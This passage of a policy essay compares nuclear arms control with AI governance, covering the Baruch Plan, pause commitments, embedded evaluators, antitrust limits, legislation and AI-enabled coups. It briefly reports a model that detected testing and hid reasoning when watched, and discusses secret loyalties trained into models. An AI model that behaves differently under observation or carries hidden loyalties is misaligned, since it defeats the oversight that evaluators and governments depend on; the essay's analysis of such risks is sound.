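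The order of events was an even bigger obstacle, because each government wanted the other to disarm or open up first. Under the American plan, the United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only once the system of control was working, and Acheson's committee had left the date to the American government. Meanwhile, the Soviet Union would have to let foreign geologists survey its territory and hand over its uranium. Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed the reverse: a treaty that would ban the weapons and require existing ones to be destroyed within three months, before any serious inspections. The commission endorsed the American plan that December by ten votes to none, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not work without the Soviets.

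Sophia Hatz's *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Several treat the Baruch Plan as a warning. Boudreaux and colleagues, whom she cites, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the plan as an attempt to cement American dominance, and that a rival will never consider a proposal fair if it locks in one country's lead. Zaidi and Dafoe also blame the plan's failure on excessive secrecy, worries about sovereignty and domestic politics.

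A fairer plan than Baruch's might also have failed. Stalin already had a bomb project and spies inside the American one. The University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy*, a collection of Soviet documents, suggests that he and his foreign minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think an agreement was possible or even desirable. Baruch's terms gave them an easy reason to refuse, but probably didn't cause the refusal. The treaty that limited the spread of nuclear weapons came in 1968, when both superpowers could destroy each other and neither wanted more countries to have the bomb.

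### The two technologies compared

The consultants of 1946 based their plan on the physical facts of atomic energy, so the plan's relevance to AI depends largely on whether similar facts hold for AI.

| | Atomic energy, 1945–54 | Frontier AI, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid for it and made it | The US government paid, and contractors ran its plants | Investors and customers pay, and companies own the models |
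| Scarce inputs | Uranium, which had no substitute | Advanced chips and electricity, though better methods reduce the need for both |
| Ease of detection | Mines and plants were large, and bomb tests left traces in the air | Large data centres are visible, but their purpose usually isn't |
| Civilian value | Mostly still to come | Already large, and spread across the economy |
| Ease of copying | A stolen design still left years of industrial work | A stolen model is a set of files that the thief can copy at once |
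| Parties able to make it | One country in 1945, two in 1949, three in 1952 | Several American companies, with Chinese ones months behind |

Scarce inputs matter most for control. The consultants said they could hope for a workable scheme only because the problem had limits, and those limits came from the need for uranium. They thought fusion on Earth was impossible for the foreseeable future, but the United States set off a hydrogen bomb, which uses fusion, only six years later. Control of uranium would still have covered the hydrogen bomb, because it needs an ordinary atomic bomb to ignite it, but few chokepoints remain effective after such a large surprise.

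Advanced chips are AI's closest equivalent to uranium, because very few companies can make them and developers need enormous numbers to train a frontier model. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz discusses, recommend controlling chips for that reason but acknowledge that the comparison has limits. Chips are harder to find because they give off no radiation, and controlling hardware can't undo the release of a trained model. A nuclear explosion also uses up its uranium, whereas one expensive training run produces a model that can run indefinitely on far fewer chips than the training required.

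Detecting a nuclear programme was harder than the table might suggest. In the summer of 1949, American intelligence thought the most likely date for a first Soviet bomb was 1953. The Soviet Union tested one that August, so analysts had misjudged the progress of an entire industry by about four years. An AI project that could be hidden among ordinary data centres would be even harder to find.

### Which arguments carry over

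The argument against relying on secrecy is stronger for AI than for atomic energy. Soviet spies got the bomb's design out of Los Alamos even though the army censored letters and guarded the gates. In another of the works that Hatz reviews, Toby Ord infers that nobody should put off AI safety research until just before powerful AI arrives and count on secrecy to provide time for it, because rivals would be too close behind. A developer makes the same mistake if it cuts its safety work now and plans to use its lead to do it later.

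The case against relying on inspection alone also applies to AI, at least when the inspectors know less than the people they inspect. A training run for a medical assistant can look much like one for a system that designs weapons, and sometimes a single run serves both purposes. Mauricio Baker, whom Hatz also cites, is more hopeful and thinks verification could be as manageable for AI as it was for nuclear weapons if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in advance.

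The consultants proposed banning the dangerous activity outside a common body, which would be much more costly for AI. In 1946 there was no nuclear industry to take over, and the government making the offer was the only one with working plants. A comparable rule today might forbid anyone outside the common body to train a model above a certain size, which would close the main business of companies worth trillions of dollars. Public ownership in one country would face a milder version of this problem. Congress nationalised plants that the government already owned, but it would have to buy or seize Anthropic.

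AI has no good equivalent of denatured fuel. The consultants thought a country would need two or three years to turn the denatured fuel from a licensed reactor into a few bombs. But anyone who can download a model can remove most of its safeguards with modest further training, so a licensing system could not treat a powerful model as safe just because its developer had trained it to refuse dangerous requests.

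Other countries had seen what the bomb did to Hiroshima, so nobody at the United Nations had to prove that it was dangerous. People still disagree about how dangerous AI is, as several works in Hatz's review point out. The AI incidents of 2026 alarmed many people but are not comparable to Hiroshima.

The source of the danger also differs. After the Baruch Plan failed, the superpowers avoided nuclear war mainly by deterring each other. Deterrence works on governments that fear retaliation, but it gives no protection if a developer loses control of its own system, and a developer that fears only its rivals may rush towards that outcome. The world survived the plan's failure partly because a bomb in storage does nothing. An AI race could end in disaster without anyone deciding to attack, so getting through the arms race without nuclear war is less reassuring than some people who compare the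 two technologies believe.

A country or company that leads a race and wants its competitors to hold back has to offer them something better than staying behind, even if its motives are sincere. In 1946 the United States offered rules for atomic energy that would have frozen its lead for years, and the Soviet Union suspected they were meant to do that. Karpf expresses the same suspicion when complaining that Amodei called for slower development while winning the race. Amodei may be entirely sincere, as many of the Americans were.

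### Daalder's case for public ownership

Ivo Daalder, the American ambassador to NATO under President Obama, argued in the summer of 2026 that governments should treat AI like nuclear technology. His article, *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?*, begins by noting that the people who best understand AI are among the most frightened of it, but are building it anyway because they fear someone else will build it first. He cites Jacob Tsimerman, who had just won the Fields Medal, mathematics' highest honour, and was leaving his university to work on AI safety at OpenAI.

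Daalder's main argument is that governments treat AI and nuclear technology inconsistently. They don't let companies own nuclear weapons, and they put civilian nuclear power under licences and international safeguards. AI developers say their technology could be as dangerous, but they face almost no regulation. He thinks asking them to restrain themselves won't work, because each believes it will lose if it stops first.

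He therefore proposes that the European Union buy Anthropic, since it takes regulation and safety seriously. He admits the idea sounds outlandish. It has also become much more expensive, because Anthropic has since gone public at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, more than six times the EU's annual budget. The founders, who hold just over half the votes, would have to agree to sell.

Even if the EU got Anthropic for free, owning it would solve little by Daalder's own reasoning. If the EU made the company more careful and slower, OpenAI and the Chinese developers would carry on, and public ownership would have taken the company rated highest in the AI Safety Index out of the lead. The Atomic Energy Commission had no domestic competitors, because the 1946 act covered everyone in the country, whereas buying one of several developers resembles a careful company dropping out of the race.

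Daalder's use of the Baruch Plan is also questionable. He says it died because it asked the one country with the bomb to surrender its advantage in return for a promise from everyone else. But the United States proposed the plan and would have kept its bombs until the controls worked. The Soviet Union, which would have had to open its territory first, refused. Daalder's version implies that a new attempt should reassure the leader, but the negotiations suggest that the follower needs at least as much reassurance.

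A reader who accepted Daalder's diagnosis replied that nuclear control depended on a chokepoint and that AI has none, since copies of models are already circulating. Daalder concedes that the barriers around advanced AI are falling every month. The reader also thought that a government needn't buy a company, because it could freeze the owners' bank accounts overnight. Many governments do have this power, but they might also use it to punish a company for refusing to help them break the law.

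Other critics question whether the two technologies are similar enough to compare. Hatz lists several, including Klyman and Piliero, and Sepasspour, who object that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology while AI has uses throughout the economy. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2025), a law paper, calls the analogy well worn and stresses that nuclear energy depends on specific materials found only in some places. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), by contrast, counts the non-proliferation treaty and the inspectors of the International Atomic Energy Agency among the strongest precedents for controlling AI. Hatz thinks a comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because it can show why a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI. That seems right, but it only justifies studying the history and doesn't support Daalder's conclusion.

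Amodei has encouraged the comparison, and Thompson used one of his remarks to argue for the state's supremacy. *The Non-Proliferation Trap* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, observes that Anthropic helped make the case that frontier AI is too dangerous to spread, and that the American government then used the same logic to argue against leaving it to a private company's discretion.

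According to Daalder, Amodei has since written that the most powerful systems may soon be less like aeroplanes or cars, whose dangers can be managed through inspection and engineering standards, and more like nuclear material that someone could turn into a weapon. An aircraft maker gets its designs certified and keeps its factories, much as a power company could keep its reactor after 1954. Under the 1946 act, however, a company that made plutonium on its own account was committing a crime. If Amodei means the comparison literally, his company, Anthropic, should not own its most powerful models. To justify keeping them under licence, he needs to explain why they are more like a reactor than like the material for a bomb.

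## Agreements and laws that would stop care from being a disadvantage

Companies can keep their models and still work under the same limits as their competitors. A developer that alone chooses to spend six weeks testing a new model may well lose first place. Requiring every frontier developer to do the same testing would remove that disadvantage.

A conditional commitment is a promise to hold back that binds only if named others hold back too. For it to work:

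- Others must be able to see a breach. Otherwise the companies will suspect one another of cheating, as Barnard and colleagues expected countries to.
- A company that breaks the promise must pay for it, in money, customers or access to a market.
- The arrangement must include everyone able to catch up. In Polborn's model, one reckless developer outside it would set the standard for everybody.

Suppose ignoring a six-week limit is worth $2 billion to a company, and the company has a one in four chance of being caught. It will be tempted unless the penalty is above $8 billion. If inspectors raise that chance to four in five, a penalty above $2.5 billion is enough. Better inspection can therefore allow a much smaller fine, but it deters nobody without a penalty.

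### Promises between rivals

OpenAI promised in its 2018 charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI first (quoted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, 2025). OpenAI suggested that a typical trigger might be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. A leader that believed this promise could slow down during the most dangerous stretch, because its closest rival would be helping it.

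But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was well-meaning and close enough, and it has strong commercial reasons to decide that none is. The charter sets no penalty for breaking the promise. The clause also applies only if a rival gets close first, and OpenAI and Anthropic have recently been about level. Even if OpenAI kept the promise, the company it helped would still have to worry about its other rivals.

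Anthropic made a more clearly conditional offer in June 2026, in an essay about recursive self-improvement, in which an AI would design its own successor. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, quotes the company as saying it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic added that a credible pause has to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. It had not settled any of these, and it stated an expectation rather than a promise, but competitors at least know what they would have to do in return.

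In July, more than 1,300 employees from every American frontier developer signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing automated AI research. Fist and Khan, of the think tank Institute for Progress, report in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that OpenAI and Anthropic both posted messages of support. Fist and Khan read the letter as implying that companies are close to fully automating AI research, that doing so would be seriously risky, and that an option to slow down would help.

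The letter asked for the means to slow down but left open whether to use them, which probably made it easier to sign. A pledge to stop working on automated research if enough people at rival companies also stopped would itself have been a conditional commitment, and would have required a much greater sacrifice from signatories.

Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, set out three steps. Companies would first let in embedded evaluators, then developers in democracies would agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and finally democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Amodei thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about deception or loss of control from the weak models of the time. He believes that even an extra year or two of alignment research could now greatly reduce the danger.

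Anthropic took the first step alone and left limits on speed to a joint arrangement. This is reasonable for a company that expects to fall behind if it slows down alone, but none of the three steps includes consequences for a company that breaks its commitments. Amodei relied on the state to deal with such companies. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* quotes him as saying that regulating all American frontier companies would work best because it would also cover unwilling companies.

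### Evaluators inside the companies

An embedded evaluator is an outside assessor who works inside a developer with access to its models and records. Six employees of METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, now have Anthropic laptops, office space and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessors, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrow redactions, which METR can criticise publicly.

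METR has the highest of three tiers of access. Evaluators in the lowest tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the company's assessment of chemical and biological weapons risks, started in that tier.

This has already given outsiders useful information. METR concluded that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron* (2026), which gives an OpenAI employee's personal views, reports that sceptics complained about a lack of rigour, partly because Anthropic had cut so much data from the public version. A competitor deciding whether to trust Anthropic would have the same complaint.

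In September Altman pledged that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside OpenAI looking for signs that models work covertly against their developers. METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns by trial and error.

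In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes all this but thinks it falls well short of the pledge. The projects are short, the evaluators can't read the company's Slack messages, and OpenAI limits whom they may talk to. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Most importantly for a conditional commitment, none of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired also said the company was retreating from Altman's pledge. One of them, Mikita Balesni, had asked colleagues why they were negotiating over access that Altman had already promised.

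OpenAI linked its use of evaluators to a different promise, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord. Trump called it "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it. The accord apparently gave OpenAI some reason to let evaluators in, but it may also have let the company cite a weaker standard than the one its chief executive had accepted two weeks earlier.

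Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf (2026) replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that banks listen to their supervisors because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator at Anthropic can publish a damning report, but customers, investors or Congress would have to act on it.

The companies also choose their own evaluators. The American Conservative points out that METR received funding from Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Amodei's sister. It also says Anthropic is paying $1 billion over five years to Accenture, which owns Faculty, another of Anthropic's evaluators. METR's report on Anthropic's acceleration suggests that such ties have not silenced METR. But a rival may still doubt an evaluator that Anthropic picked, so it would be better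 for a regulator to choose the evaluators.

### Why rivals may not be allowed to agree

If the leading developers agreed to limit how fast they develop AI, they might break the law. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American competition statute, prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits against its harms, but Felstead explains that they automatically condemn a few kinds, including agreements between competitors to limit output. A joint pause would limit what the companies develop and sell, so a court might condemn it without considering whether it improved safety.

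Even if a court weighed the benefits, safety might not count as one. American engineers once defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the defence as an attack on the basic policy of the Sherman Act. Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI companies, because a catastrophe would mostly hurt people who never bought the product. But a company's lawyers also have to consider years of litigation, damages of three times the loss, and state attorneys general who need not follow federal policy.

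The legal risk of a pause depends on its design. Under a scheme proposed by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, a developer whose model fails a test for dangerous capabilities pauses work on it. Other developers then pause work on similar models until someone has found and fixed the problem. If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is little legal risk because there is no agreement, but there is also little assurance that anyone will stop. A formal agreement carries the most legal risk. Companies could instead each sign a contract with the same auditor, who would run the tests and trigger the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible, though one company's failure would still hold back another's products.

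He notes that the same commitments, notifications, verification and consequences for defectors that would make a pause effective would also help to prove an unlawful agreement. The conditional commitments that worked best would therefore be the easiest to prosecute. OpenAI might face the same problem if it ever agreed with a rival to carry out its charter clause.

Miller (2026) writes in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that Amodei asked in September for an antitrust waiver that would let competing developers discuss joint limits on the pace of AI development. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse". They have some reason to be suspicious, because companies that discuss when to train and release models also learn a lot that would help them avoid competing on price.

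Felstead wants a narrow mechanism. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission could publish guidance on when safety agreements should get a full hearing, but it wouldn't bind private plaintiffs or the states. The cleanest solution is a law that requires every developer to stop at certain thresholds, because a company that obeys a legal duty isn't conspiring with anyone.

### State and European law

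California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027, and Anthropic has also backed a bill in Illinois. These measures mostly require disclosure. In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have required yearly outside audits of the largest developers, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it.

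Disclosure helps outsiders notice a breach only if the company discloses the rules it actually follows. Anthropic wrote a framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its separate Responsible Scaling Policy. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi treats this as a sign that companies will write one document for the law and another that they actually follow. SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation is also tiny compared with the $2 billion gain in the invented example.

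The state has other ways to penalize a developer. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, and the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. Proposals in California that month covered emergency shutdown and independent monitors. If the state chose the monitors, they would avoid the suspicion that evaluators face when companies pick them. An order to shut down a model could deter a breach better than a fine, because the company would lose whatever it had gained.

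The European Union has stronger powers. Under its AI Act, the European Commission can fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with Anthropic's October revenue of $81 billion a year, the limit would be about $2.4 billion. A fine that large would outweigh the invented gain if the company were certain to be caught, but would be far too small if the chance of being caught were one in four. The Commission can also restrict a model or order its withdrawal from the European market, which could cost the company far more.

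The act covers any company that sells in Europe, so American and Chinese developers face the same rules there. But it mostly applies once a model is on the market. A developer that kept its best model in-house to speed up its own research could largely avoid it. Amodei thinks the danger is growing fastest from this kind of internal use.

### What a federal law could require

Anthropic proposed a federal framework in June 2026. According to The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*, it would cover developers that use more than 10^25 calculations to train a model and either earn over $500 million from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. They would have to publish a risk report every six months and report serious incidents within 15 days. Outside testers would check for dangers related to cybersecurity, biological weapons, loss of control and automated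 research. An agency could block or withdraw a model.

Amodei's second essay, of 30 November, listed five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on recursive self-improvement, and pacing. Common Dreams reports that companies would assess risks before training an advanced model or using it internally. This would close much of the gap in European law. Pacing would require companies to meet safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

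The speed limit shows that a company may accept a much longer delay when a common rule also binds its rivals. According to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Anthropic now waits 14 days before letting any new model that advances the frontier help build later ones, except in safety work. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. A two-week wait fits easily within a typical seven-week lead, but a wait of two or three months would outlast it.

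A 60-day wait would limit a developer to at most six rounds a year of using a new model to help build the next, and a 90-day wait would limit it to four, however quickly the models worked. The developer could still make each round larger, or describe some of its capabilities research as safety work, since the two often overlap. Outsiders couldn't see it do either, so Amodei's speed limit depends on his embedded evaluators.

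The OpenAI employee who writes Hyperdimensional supports laws that keep people in control of AI development, but he fears that wider restrictions would treat any use of AI to improve AI as dangerous, even though developers have used AI this way for years. A waiting period addresses part of his objection because developers could still use older models in the meantime.

80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) compares safety checkpoints with a limit on computing power. A company that reaches a checkpoint must prove its model is safe before making it more powerful. The delay therefore lasts until the safety problem is solved, but someone must be able to judge whether the company has proved it. GPT-6 Astra detected about half the time that researchers were testing it, and it wrote down less of its reasoning when told that someone would read it. OpenAI released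 the model even though the testers had said they couldn't tell whether it was safe.

A checkpoint also comes late, because by then the dangerous model already exists and someone could steal it. A cap on the computing power used for a single model would apply earlier and be simpler to check. But researchers keep finding ways to train models with less computing power, so a fixed cap would allow more capable models every year. If efficiency doubled every year, a developer could get eight times as much out of the same computing power after three years.

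Zvi worries that companies could game any reports and tests the law requires. He thinks xAI or Meta might do so most readily, but that Anthropic could too. He and Amodei agree that the federal law Amodei proposes should leave states free to go further in most areas, and that complying with it shouldn't protect a company from lawsuits over harm it causes by carelessness. Liability makes a company pay after an accident, but it doesn't deter accidents too large for any company to compensate.

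### The new Congress

Democrats will take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). In an 80,000 Hours podcast episode about the election, Rob Wiblin gives them at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. If the Democratic senators all voted together, they would need four Republicans to reach the 60 votes that overcome a filibuster. Wiblin thinks that is probably possible because several Republicans, including Josh Hawley and John Kennedy, already want action on AI.

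A presidential veto is a much bigger obstacle. Trump opposes binding rules, and overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives, so the Democrats would need 11 more votes in the Senate and as many as 40 in the House. Wiblin expects that a bill weak enough to win that many Republicans might not be worth much.

Congress could still attach provisions to bills the president can't easily reject, such as the annual defence bill, and question company staff under oath about unpublished safety tests. It could also pass measures that both parties support, perhaps including mandatory incident reports and whistleblower protection. These steps would mostly make breaches easier to see. A rule that slowed every developer probably couldn't pass until the White House changed its mind or there was another incident at least as shocking as the attack on Hugging Face. Wiblin advises people to draft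 good laws before such an incident, because legislators will be angrier and more rushed afterwards.

Public opinion is less of an obstacle. Amodei cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want safety rules even if they slow AI down. But Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, reports that Amodei's specific proposals were poorly received outside Anthropic.

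### Slowing down or stopping across borders

A national law can't bind a developer abroad. Anthropic's own conditions for a meaningful pause require several well-resourced developers, in several countries, to stop under the same conditions and to verify that the others have stopped. Verification might combine several methods:

1. Governments would count advanced chips, starting with sales records.
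2. Inspectors would look for data centres, which draw a lot of power and give off a lot of heat.
3. At each site, they would check what the chips were doing. The computer scientist Yonadav Shavit proposed in 2023 that developers save copies of a model during training. Inspectors could then repeat a stretch of the training to see whether they got the same result.
4. Staff who knew of a secret project would have a safe way to report it.

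Each verification method would miss some things, such as smuggled chips, and governments would worry that inspectors might steal the models. The methods would work better together, because a state that broke the agreement would have to hide its chips, its electricity use and its employees all at once.

An agreement to stop would be easier to verify than one to slow down. If no one may train a model above a certain size, any such training run is a violation, as a private uranium mine would have been under the Acheson-Lilienthal plan. An agreement to slow down allows some large training runs, so inspectors have to measure progress. Zvi reports that OpenAI has published how the perplexity of its models has changed over time and suggested it as a measure of pace. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. But OpenAI measured it during pretraining, and a developer could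 make a model far more capable in later training without affecting that score.

If nobody trained large models during a pause, researchers could still find better methods, and progress might jump when the pause ended. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states might build AI first and partly because he expects great benefits. He also believes AI can be built safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Zvi would like him to say whether he would favour a pause that included everyone. Such a pause would remove the worry about authoritarian states, so readers could judge from his answer how much his other reasons matter to him.

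The Casar-Sanders bill to outlaw superintelligence would be simple to explain, and Wiblin expects "ban superintelligence" to become the slogan after a serious incident. But the bill alone would stop only the American companies, not their foreign competitors.

### Rules that suit the incumbents

Many critics suspect that the leading companies want rules to protect their lead. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) describes Amodei's plan as a classic way of raising rivals' costs, in which Anthropic accepts evaluators first and then asks the government to impose them on everyone else. The American Conservative adds that only rich, established companies could afford to comply, and raises particular concern about open-source models.

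The spending and revenue thresholds in Anthropic's framework partly address this, because a small start-up would fall below them. Amodei has also declined a ban on stricter state laws and protection from lawsuits, both of which a self-interested incumbent would want. A wait that applies only to models that advance the frontier mostly delays whoever is ahead, so it should help followers catch up.

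The companies could still profit from a slower race. They would spend less on training and sell each model for longer before a better one replaced it, which is much what a cartel would want. The limit can still be a good idea, since a safety rule can benefit the public while making money for the companies it restrains. But the potential for profit is a good reason for a public body to set the limit, and to consult open-source developers and customers first.

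According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, complains that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but says nothing about aligning the officials who could switch it off. The Pentagon's treatment of Anthropic makes this concern hard to dismiss. Congress could reduce the danger by listing the grounds on which an agency may block a model, applying them to every developer, and letting courts quickly review any decision to block one.

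### Developers that stay outside

In September, Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times called Amodei's plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. American companies that obeyed the limits might lose their lead if Chinese developers ignored them.

Some evidence supports this fear. When DeepSeek released a new model in December 2025, it published nothing to show it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. Anyone could download the model, so DeepSeek couldn't take it back if it proved dangerous. In Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*, Shakeel Hashim pointed out that the apparent lack of testing gave American companies an excuse to cut corners too, but also made international agreements more urgent.

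Amodei replies that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. He estimates that its models are rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones. A 90-day wait would use up about half of a six-month lead even if it stopped all progress at the American companies, which it wouldn't. Chinese developers also learn from American models, and Wiblin thinks the Chinese government may be stealing them. To the extent that this is true, Chinese developers would also slow down if the American companies slowed down and protected their models better.

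An agreement need not include a rival that can't catch up. Anthropic argues that democracies have a substantial lead in computing power and should protect it, and Amodei supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. If the controls work, American companies can slow down without waiting for China to sign an agreement. But the controls also make China less likely to sign, because to Beijing a shared limit on the pace of AI development, combined with a shortage of chips, looks like a plan to keep China behind. The Soviet Union had the same objection to the Baruch Plan. The United States could give China a reason to join by offering to sell more chips to data centres that are open to inspectors. The United States would then have to accept a smaller lead, at least in computing power, in return for knowing what China did with the chips.

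## Public, shared and international projects, and the danger of concentrated power

An agreement between the United States and China to inspect each other's data centres would still leave two rival sets of developers. Other proposals would change who holds the models, usually by merging projects so that a careful developer has no close rival to lose to. But merging projects risks concentrating power in a few people whom no one else could stop.

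The main proposals differ in who would own the models, who would decide what to do with them and who could use them:

| Arrangement | Owner | Who decides | Who may use the models | What happens to the race |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One national project | A government, or companies under its orders | That government | Whoever it permits | Ends between the country's companies, continues between countries |
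| A partnership of the United States and its allies | Governments and companies together | Mainly the US government | Licensed users in member countries | Ends between members, continues with China |
| An international project with weighted votes | Member countries, plus investors without votes | The United States on most questions, a large majority on major ones | Members, and other countries that stop training frontier models | Ends between members, and with China if it joins or stops |
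| Companies with shareholders worldwide | Private investors, funds and governments | Holders of voting shares, under the host country's laws | Customers | Continues, unless the host country backs one company |
| Companies half owned by a public fund | The public and the existing shareholders | Whoever holds the votes | Customers | Continues, unless the fund uses its votes to slow every company |

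### How AI could help a few people seize a state

In August 1991 a group of Soviet officials detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Commandos refused to storm the parliament building where Boris Yeltsin was holding out, and the coup collapsed within three days. People who want to seize a state have always needed many others to cooperate. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that AI could remove this protection in three ways:

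- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey them personally. Such a system wouldn't have relatives in the crowd or fear a later trial.
- Someone could train a secret loyalty into a model that appears to serve everyone. If armies and ministries adopted the model, the loyalty would spread with it. A model that helped to build its successor could pass the loyalty on.
- A few people could keep for themselves a model that was far better than anyone else's at planning, hacking or designing weapons.

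A company's leaders are best placed to plant a secret loyalty in a model because their staff train it, while a president is better placed to replace soldiers with AI openly because he commands them. Both company control and government control therefore carry a danger of concentrated power, but a company and a government that stay independent can partly check each other. Officials can have experts look for hidden loyalties in the company's models, and the company can refuse to build an AI army that obeys one person. A single state-run project would weaken both checks.

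Davidson and his co-authors want developers to train models to refuse to help with a coup, and to let outsiders test the models for secret loyalties. The Pentagon's demand for "all lawful uses" should not cover a coup, which is unlawful, but the Pentagon might still resist the refusal training. A model can refuse an unlawful order only if it is allowed to judge whether the order is lawful, and the D.C. Circuit's majority worried about a supplier's model refusing tasks in the middle of an operation.

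### One Western project or several

Hadshar and Davidson had earlier compared a single Western project with several competing ones in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). Forethought is a nonprofit that studies how the world might handle the arrival of advanced AI.

A single project would have no Western competitor, although teams inside it might still race one another. Merging companies into one project would add little safety, however, if competition and regulation already worked well. Competing companies look for faults in one another's systems and publish safety research to appear responsible, and governments can use rules to curb some of their haste.

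Pooling the West's chips should make the project faster and lengthen its lead over China. With a longer lead, it could pause for a while between human-level AI and superintelligence, when Hadshar and Davidson think a pause would be most valuable. But China might respond by merging its own projects, trying harder to steal the models, or blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. The Western project might also be bureaucratic and less inventive than the companies it replaced. And politicians who had created it to beat China might find it hard to order a pause, however far ahead it was, just as a developer that cuts its safety work to win might find it hard to be careful later, as it had promised.

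The effect on security is also unclear. A single project would have fewer systems to break into, and a government could give it the best protection available, but it would also be a much more attractive target. Hadshar and Davidson expect a merger to keep out most thieves, but not necessarily China, which is highly skilled and would have an even stronger motive to steal.

Their main worry is that a single project would concentrate power. Companies that compete for customers have to sell something close to their best models, so other people can use them. Each company also employs people who could recognise misconduct at a rival and would gain by exposing it. A single project could keep its best model to itself, and few outsiders would know enough to notice if that model had a secret loyalty. The project would also work much more closely with the government, since a president can give one project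 more attention than he could give each of five.

Hadshar and Davidson guess that merging would do more harm than good because of this concentration of power, though they stress how uncertain they are. Their guess depends partly on their estimate that the chance of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals is below 10%, which is lower than many people in the field think.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a merger would cut the risk of losing control of AI from 10% to 7% but raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship from 2% to 6%. Someone who thinks the two outcomes are equally bad should oppose the merger, because the combined risk rises from 12% to 13%, while someone who thinks losing control is twice as bad should support it. The answer changes when losing control is about a third worse than dictatorship, and few people could claim to compare the two that precisely.

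The case for one project is strongest if the alternative is competition without rules. In 2024 Hadshar and Davidson thought it fairly feasible to regulate the worst effects of racing between Western companies. Two years later the United States has a voluntary accord and a president who opposes binding rules. The case for a merger would also be stronger if the government could protect one organisation from spies but not several, or if China lacked the chips to respond. Still, the government that failed to regulate the companies would probably be the one running the project. As Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge, both a single project and regulated competition need a competent government to work well, so a government that can't manage one probably can't manage the other.

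Some people think a merger will happen anyway, because training will become too expensive for more than one project. Hadshar and Davidson reply that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two projects could split the revenue and both make a profit. A government that wants to be involved for national security can also contract with several companies, as it does for weapons.

### Safeguards for a single project

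A well-designed national project would do as little as possible itself. Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting it to the first stage of training and to safety tests, and requiring it to share models close to its best with several companies, which would refine them and compete to sell them. The law could also limit the project's right to make money, and bar it from lobbying, buying advertisements or investing in the media. The project would have to disclose what its models could do and how risky they were.

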